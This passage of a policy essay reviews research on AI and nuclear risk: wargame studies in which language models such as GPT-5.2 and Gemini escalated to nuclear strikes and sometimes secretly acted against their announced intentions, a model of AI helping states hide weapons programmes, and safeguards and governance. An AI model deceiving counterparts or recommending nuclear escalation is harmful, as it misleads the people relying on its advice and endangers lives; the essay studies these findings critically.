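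*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other and themselves, over 329 turns. The two sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate accidents.

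At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two occurred because the accident rule escalated lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, so the 95% may include strikes that neither side chose. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had deadlines. Without a time limit, it lost every game against another model and rarely used nuclear weapons. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it won 75% of the time and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns.

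Using a different method, Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 expert-written crises and policy problems, in thousands of variants, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation crises, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though threats of nuclear use ranged from 8% to 22%.

The length of Payne's games explains part of the gap. They averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios, the accident rule, the models and a format that lets one side's escalation provoke the other's.

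In Jensen and colleagues' study, models often answered the same escalation prompt differently. All five repetitions agreed for only 43% of the prompts, and for 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of cases when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The difference could reflect prejudice or a fair reading of North Korean doctrine.

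On arms control questions where the models could only accept or refuse cooperation, GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. When a sample of these questions also offered "None of the above", models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, as a human negotiator might. The high refusal rate therefore may not show that AI advice would feed an arms race.

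These games are weak evidence of how states would behave. A model has no family or country to lose, and it doesn't have to persuade a cabinet or rely on officers to carry out an order. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of games in one simulation. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated such weapons as usable. The study by Jensen and colleagues also has no human answers for comparison. It cites an earlier experiment with a US–China crisis, in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts, but that experiment did not offer nuclear options.

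The experiments are more useful as tests of software that armies might buy. A staff officer who gave a model the same facts twice and asked for options could get a nuclear threat the first time and a diplomatic note the second. This inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on such advice in a crisis, but it has little bearing on how many missiles a government orders.

Leo Keay thinks leaders could also use these simulations before a crisis, to study many ways it could lead to nuclear use and to spot dangerous assumptions. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, he calls games like Payne's too abstract. He gave his own model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, then ran it hundreds of times on crises such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear use usually began when one side was about to lose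 a regional war, and it mostly stayed limited. Keay takes it as support that his results agree with wargames played by people, but some of that agreement may come from the wargame lessons he gave the model.

### Why the arsenals are growing now

China is the most plausible case of AI affecting a nuclear arsenal. Its stockpile has roughly doubled since 2020, and in 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images. The Tsinghua paper on tracking mobile launchers had come out three years before that. Silos are also a sensible response to the fear that mobile launchers can be tracked. An attacker already knows where silos are, so better tracking doesn't help, and the attacker has to use at least one warhead on each.

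But older reasons could also explain these silos. China has objected for decades to American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles, and a larger force helps against both. Silos also suit launch on warning. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in 2024 that political motives mattered a great deal, especially the Xi Jinping government's belief that a stronger arsenal would make the United States accept China's rise. Beijing has not explained the silos, so outsiders can't tell how much AI influenced the decision, if at all, though AI probably added to an existing fear.

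The United States is replacing its nuclear weapons systems mostly because they are old. The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 and the first Ohio-class submarine in 1981. Plans to replace both predate today's AI models, and the replacements would not enlarge either fleet. If fear of AI helped cause China's build-up, it could also affect the American arsenal indirectly, through calls to match China.

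Russia has spent years replacing Soviet-era missiles, and its new types of weapon are mainly a response to American missile defences. Its underwater drone Poseidon may need advanced software to navigate across an ocean, but AI is not the reason Russia is building it. Kimball, who wants strict limits on AI in nuclear operations, attributes all three countries' build-ups to perceived gaps in deterrence and describes AI as a new, additional danger.

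The lack of AI rules is to blame for states building and alerting more nuclear weapons only if such rules would remove the fear that drives them to do it. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not reassure an admiral who thought an enemy could find his missile submarines. A ban on using AI to track them might, but navies use the same sensors and software to hunt ordinary attack submarines, and nobody could check what the software was looking for. Rules that kept uncrewed vessels away from missile submarines, or forbade attacks on warning satellites, would address the fear more directly and would apply whether or not the attacker used AI.

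The same is true of alert levels. Kimball proposes automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, but he also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. A state that no longer planned to fire within minutes could wait to see whether a warning was real, regardless of what software had produced it.

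## Whether AI makes the bomb easier to acquire in secret

A government that breaks its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty usually needs secrecy, because other states may respond with sanctions or air strikes once they find out. AI could help those who hide nuclear programmes or those who look for them, so the third claim depends on which side it helps more.

### The barrier that software leaves standing

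The plants that supply uranium or plutonium for a bomb are expensive and usually take years to build, and outsiders can detect them. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the later work of turning the material into a weapon is much harder to observe. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have therefore concentrated on the material, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain and the best warning that somebody is trying to build one.

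*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study funded by a Pentagon agency, sums up AI's effect on nuclear programmes as "efficiency, not accessibility". AI software might help engineers search the scientific literature, run simulations and maintain equipment, and help buyers find suppliers. A programme could then need fewer specialists and less time, but it would still need plants to produce uranium or plutonium.

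The study's evidence is mostly expert opinion, because there are few real cases to examine. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the core nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and allied countries. They broadly agreed that AI helps people who already have the expertise work faster and does much less for beginners. Many also said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

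It is less clear which states would gain most. Bajema and Zarka write that the advantage goes to those with expertise and resources, but also that AI may help newcomers more than established nuclear powers, which perfected their designs long ago. Together, these statements fit a state with money and capable engineers but no experience of nuclear weapons, not a terrorist group.

### A model of hiding and finding

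Allison and Herzog use two scores to model the race between evaders and detectors. P measures how well technology helps a state keep a nuclear programme secret, and D measures how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can find one. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the detectors begin well ahead.

The evaders' score grows smoothly, because companies improve general-purpose technology all the time for their own commercial reasons. After t years it is

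P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where g sets the speed and 120 is a ceiling that stands for physical limits such as the supply of material. The detectors' score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve their methods only after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. It goes up to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven.

The gap between the scores, G = P − D, sets the chance that somebody discovers a secret attempt:

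chance of discovery = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4G)).

When the detectors lead by 10 points, they find 98% of attempts. When the scores are level they find 55%, and when they trail by 10 points they find only about 12%. The chance never drops below 10%, since a defector or a lucky intercept can always expose a programme. (An earlier version of the formula in the paper has a sign the wrong way round, which would make discovery more likely as the evaders pulled ahead.)

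Allison and Herzog model states as starting secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years, and then try three speeds of AI growth. The doubling time is three years in the slow case, roughly the pace at which 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery spread. It is about two years in the medium case and seven months in the fast case.

The results can be approximated by hand because discovery switches so quickly from nearly certain to unlikely. Each year in which the evaders lead adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected attempts, and the other years add almost nothing. In the slow case, the evaders overtake after 6.3 years and lead for the remaining 3.7 years of the decade, which gives 3.7 × 0.045 ≈ 0.17 undetected attempts.

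| AI growth | Evaders overtake after | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | With large detection investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 years | 0.17 | about 0 |
| Medium | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected number of 0.40 isn't a 40% chance, because more than one attempt could escape notice. If attempts occur independently, the chance of at least one is

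1 − e^(−0.40) ≈ 33%.

These are attempts that nobody discovers, and some of them would fail anyway. The chance of a new nuclear-armed state would be lower.

### Why better detection fails when AI grows fast

The large investments in the last column raise the detectors' score to 62 after one year, 72 after three and 82 after six, and also make detection more sensitive to each point of the gap. With slow AI growth, they keep the detectors ahead for the whole decade. With fast growth, the evaders overtake after 1.4 years instead of 1.1, so the investments delay this by only about four months.

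The risk is higher if more states try to build a bomb in secret when they expect to avoid detection. Allison and Herzog let the attempt rate rise towards four times its starting value when the evaders are far ahead. In the fast case, the expected number of undetected attempts then rises from 0.40 to 1.44, a 76% chance of at least one. The investments reduce it to 0.90, or a 59% chance. They help more here than in the table because fewer states try when the lead is smaller, even if it is still large enough to hide a programme.

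Allison and Herzog conclude that detection can cope with moderate AI growth but not with fast growth. If growth is fast, they favour limits on the technology itself, such as export controls or restrictions on releasing the trained files of powerful models, and measures that give states less reason to want a bomb, such as security guarantees. This follows from the formula, because once the evaders are well ahead, another ten points for the detectors hardly changes the chance of discovery, whereas halving the number of states that try always halves the formula's result.

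They also find that when growth is steep, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. If the model is roughly right, it would therefore be a serious mistake for governments to wait for the next scandal before paying for better detection.

### What the numbers rest on

Nobody has measured either score; Allison and Herzog chose values that seemed plausible. They describe the model as a way of organising the problem rather than a forecast, and have put a version online where readers can change the inputs. Changing one input at a time in the fast case, without the extra attempts, shows how much the result depends on each.

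| Change to the fast case | Expected undetected attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Half as many attempts | 0.20 |
| AI doubles every four months, not seven | 0.42 |
| Minimum chance of discovery of 15%, not 10% | 0.38 |
| A separate 10% chance of discovery in each of five years | 0.26 |
| Evaders' ceiling of 45, not 120 | under 0.01 |

Even faster AI would hardly change the result, because the evaders already lead for almost the entire decade. At a constant attempt rate, the result can't exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45. Changing the minimum chance of discovery also has little effect. The paper claims that raising it to 15% would halve the risk in the fast cases, but its equation gives a reduction of about 6%.

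The ceiling on the evaders' score makes the largest difference by far. Allison and Herzog set it at 120, well above anything the detectors reach, so the evaders always win eventually and the speed of AI progress only affects when. If the need for uranium or plutonium capped the evaders' score at 45, the detectors would stay ahead however fast AI improved. The choice of ceiling therefore assumes an answer to the central disagreement about AI and secret nuclear programmes.

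The reassuring result for slow growth is also weaker than it looks, because even with the investments, the evaders reach the detectors' score after 10.3 years, just after the modeled period ends. Over fifteen years, with no further upgrades, the same equations give about 0.2 undetected attempts with the investments and 0.4 without them.

The attempt rate of about 0.05 a year comes from a guess that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme. Allison and Herzog compare it with the two known secret programmes that began after 1991, Iran's and Syria's, which work out at 0.06 a year. But this count leaves out undetected programmes, which are the ones the model is about.

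The ten states are also an awkward choice because they already have the relevant technical knowledge, so an AI model that explains it would help them least. They have gone without the bomb mainly for political reasons or because they expected to be caught. AI would change their position only if it made a weapons program easier to hide, and the argument that it would is weaker than the argument that it makes the technical knowledge easier to learn.

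In the model, detectors also get the same upgrades no matter how fast AI improves. If AI doubled in ability every seven months, satellite analysts and customs officers would presumably use it too. Allison and Herzog reply that public agencies adopt new tools slowly, and the record supports them, but it seems too pessimistic to assume that inspectors would gain nothing extra from faster AI growth.

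### Whether states could absorb the help

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects AI to have a small net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), he argues that new technology rarely produces a wave of new nuclear states, partly because secret nuclear programmes are bureaucracies, which are slow to adopt new tools. A state has to get access to the technology, put it to use and fit it into a large existing programme. Meanwhile, other governments respond with export controls, sabotage and closer monitoring.

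His test case is the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If ready-made help ever sped up proliferation, it should have done so here. But the plans Khan had stolen were incomplete, described a design that its European owners had abandoned, and came without the practical knowledge of the people who had drawn them. Pakistan needed about six years to get its version working, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took an average of two. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties.

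The network also exposed its customers, because they all bought similar parts and American and British intelligence could recognise the purchases. By 2000 the two countries knew about shipments to Libya, and in 2003 they had a ship stopped after following its cargo from the factory. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this equipment slowed proliferation overall.

North Korea fits that conclusion poorly. It chose a better design, learned to make the parts itself, and probably has a larger arsenal as a result. Montgomery answers that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and so did not depend on Khan's machines, but that is not true of its later bombs.

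Allison and Herzog accept that earlier technologies were hard to absorb, but think AI is different. Khan's customers got drawings and second-hand parts but not the experience to use them, which a sufficiently good AI model might supply. Ordinary firms and universities already use such models, so a government wouldn't have to train people from scratch. Allison and Herzog compare this with Ukraine, whose hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone force.

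The comparison with the Ukrainian pilots works for getting started, since anyone can learn to use a chatbot in an afternoon, but less well for the rest of a nuclear programme. The pilots already knew how to fly, and they practised daily on cheap drones they could afford to crash. A nuclear engineer would have to judge whether the model's advice was right with few chances to test it. Models still give wrong answers that sound convincing, and a programme that trusted one could lose years, as Pakistan did with Khan's plans.

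Bajema and Zarka think AI models can write down some of what experts know but can't yet replace skill that people acquire through practice. They add that this could change quickly if AI learned to control robots in laboratories and factories. Montgomery's argument is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the 2030s. In the model's terms, all three writers are saying that the evaders' score grows slowly or has a low ceiling, and either assumption removes most of the risk in the fast case.

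### How inspectors use AI

AI already helps inspectors, mostly with routine work. The EU's nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, has cameras in plants across Europe, and people have to go through the footage between visits. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new tool picks out the moments when something relevant may have happened. Over six months, it cut the events that inspectors had to review closely from 700 to 11. The Centre is the European Commission's own laboratory and built the tool, so its claim that the tool still catches everything important deserves an independent check.

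That saves many hours, but the cameras are in plants that governments have declared, and Iraq and Syria hid theirs. To find a secret site, analysts have to combine satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips, and AI has a more mixed record there. Montgomery cites one American pilot project in which software searched open news articles for signs of nuclear proliferation and missed known cases. Allison and Herzog report that software that scans heat images from satellites has shown some promise, but states can disguise the signs it looks for.

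The IAEA uses machine learning to help its analysts with open-source information, among other tasks. This could be more valuable than faster video review, since in 2024 the agency had still not finished checking 61 states for undeclared activity. But Schiff and Ashtakala, in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (2026), find that such tools have been slow to move beyond trials and national projects. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists advanced analytics, including AI, among the capabilities for which the agency seeks support. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, says AI still needs a person to check that it is right, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

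A false alarm does more harm here than in video review, where it wastes about a minute of an inspector's time. If software wrongly flags a factory in a hostile country, the agency may have to demand access, and a government that wants a pretext for an attack may use the result to justify one. Analysts will therefore want to see the reasons behind an alert, which many AI systems can't provide in a form that a diplomat could present to the IAEA's board.

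### Rules on armies and models made for offices

A government that wanted AI's help with a secret bomb would probably use the kind of model that companies sell for programming, chemistry and office work, rather than a military system. Allison and Herzog point out that developers train these models to be good at mathematics and science because customers pay for it, so nobody has to build a model specifically for nuclear weapons work.

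The rules under discussion in Geneva would not affect whether AI helps a state build a bomb in secret. A ban on autonomous weapons would govern how armies attack targets, and a pledge of human control would govern who decides to launch a nuclear missile. A state could obey both while its scientists asked a commercial AI model questions about building a bomb. Even a treaty on every military use of AI would add little, because a secret weapons programme already breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a second treaty would hardly stop a government willing to break the first.

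Rules on civilian AI bear more directly on the danger of secret nuclear acquisition than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, but it obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its recitals include lower barriers to nuclear weapons among those risks. Allison and Herzog also want the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of about forty states that coordinate export controls, to cover models that anyone can download and adapt.

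Downloadable models are the hardest case for any such rule. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and notice who keeps making them. Montgomery's point about Khan's customers applies here, because a government that relied on a foreign company's model would leave evidence with that company, whereas one that ran a downloaded model on its own machines would not. Chip export controls might limit the size of the models it can train, but running a finished model takes far less computing power.

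Governments and developers can also test how much help a model gives. Bajema and Zarka recommend frequent tests of many models against a fixed baseline. Companies struggle to do this alone in the nuclear field because judging whether an answer is useful may require classified knowledge. Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warheads. In 2025 they announced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early trials. That figure does not measure how much an unfiltered model could help a state that already has nuclear engineers.

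Diplomats have barely begun to discuss these issues. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira, 2026) calls the discussion of AI at meetings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty vague, and suggests that members start with a technical, less divisive topic, such as AI that helps IAEA inspectors. Better inspections would directly address the third claim and would not require agreement on how armies may use AI.

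Limits on military AI could still indirectly affect whether a state wants a bomb. A country that expected a neighbour's drone swarms to overwhelm its army might decide that only nuclear weapons could protect it. A treaty that kept those swarms small would remove one motive. This idea is reasonable, since Allison and Herzog consider security fears the strongest driver of nuclear programmes, but neither they nor Montgomery gives a case in which fear of AI led a government to seek the bomb. The states that sought it in the past had other fears, mostly of a nuclear-armed rival, a stronger neighbour or losing a protector.
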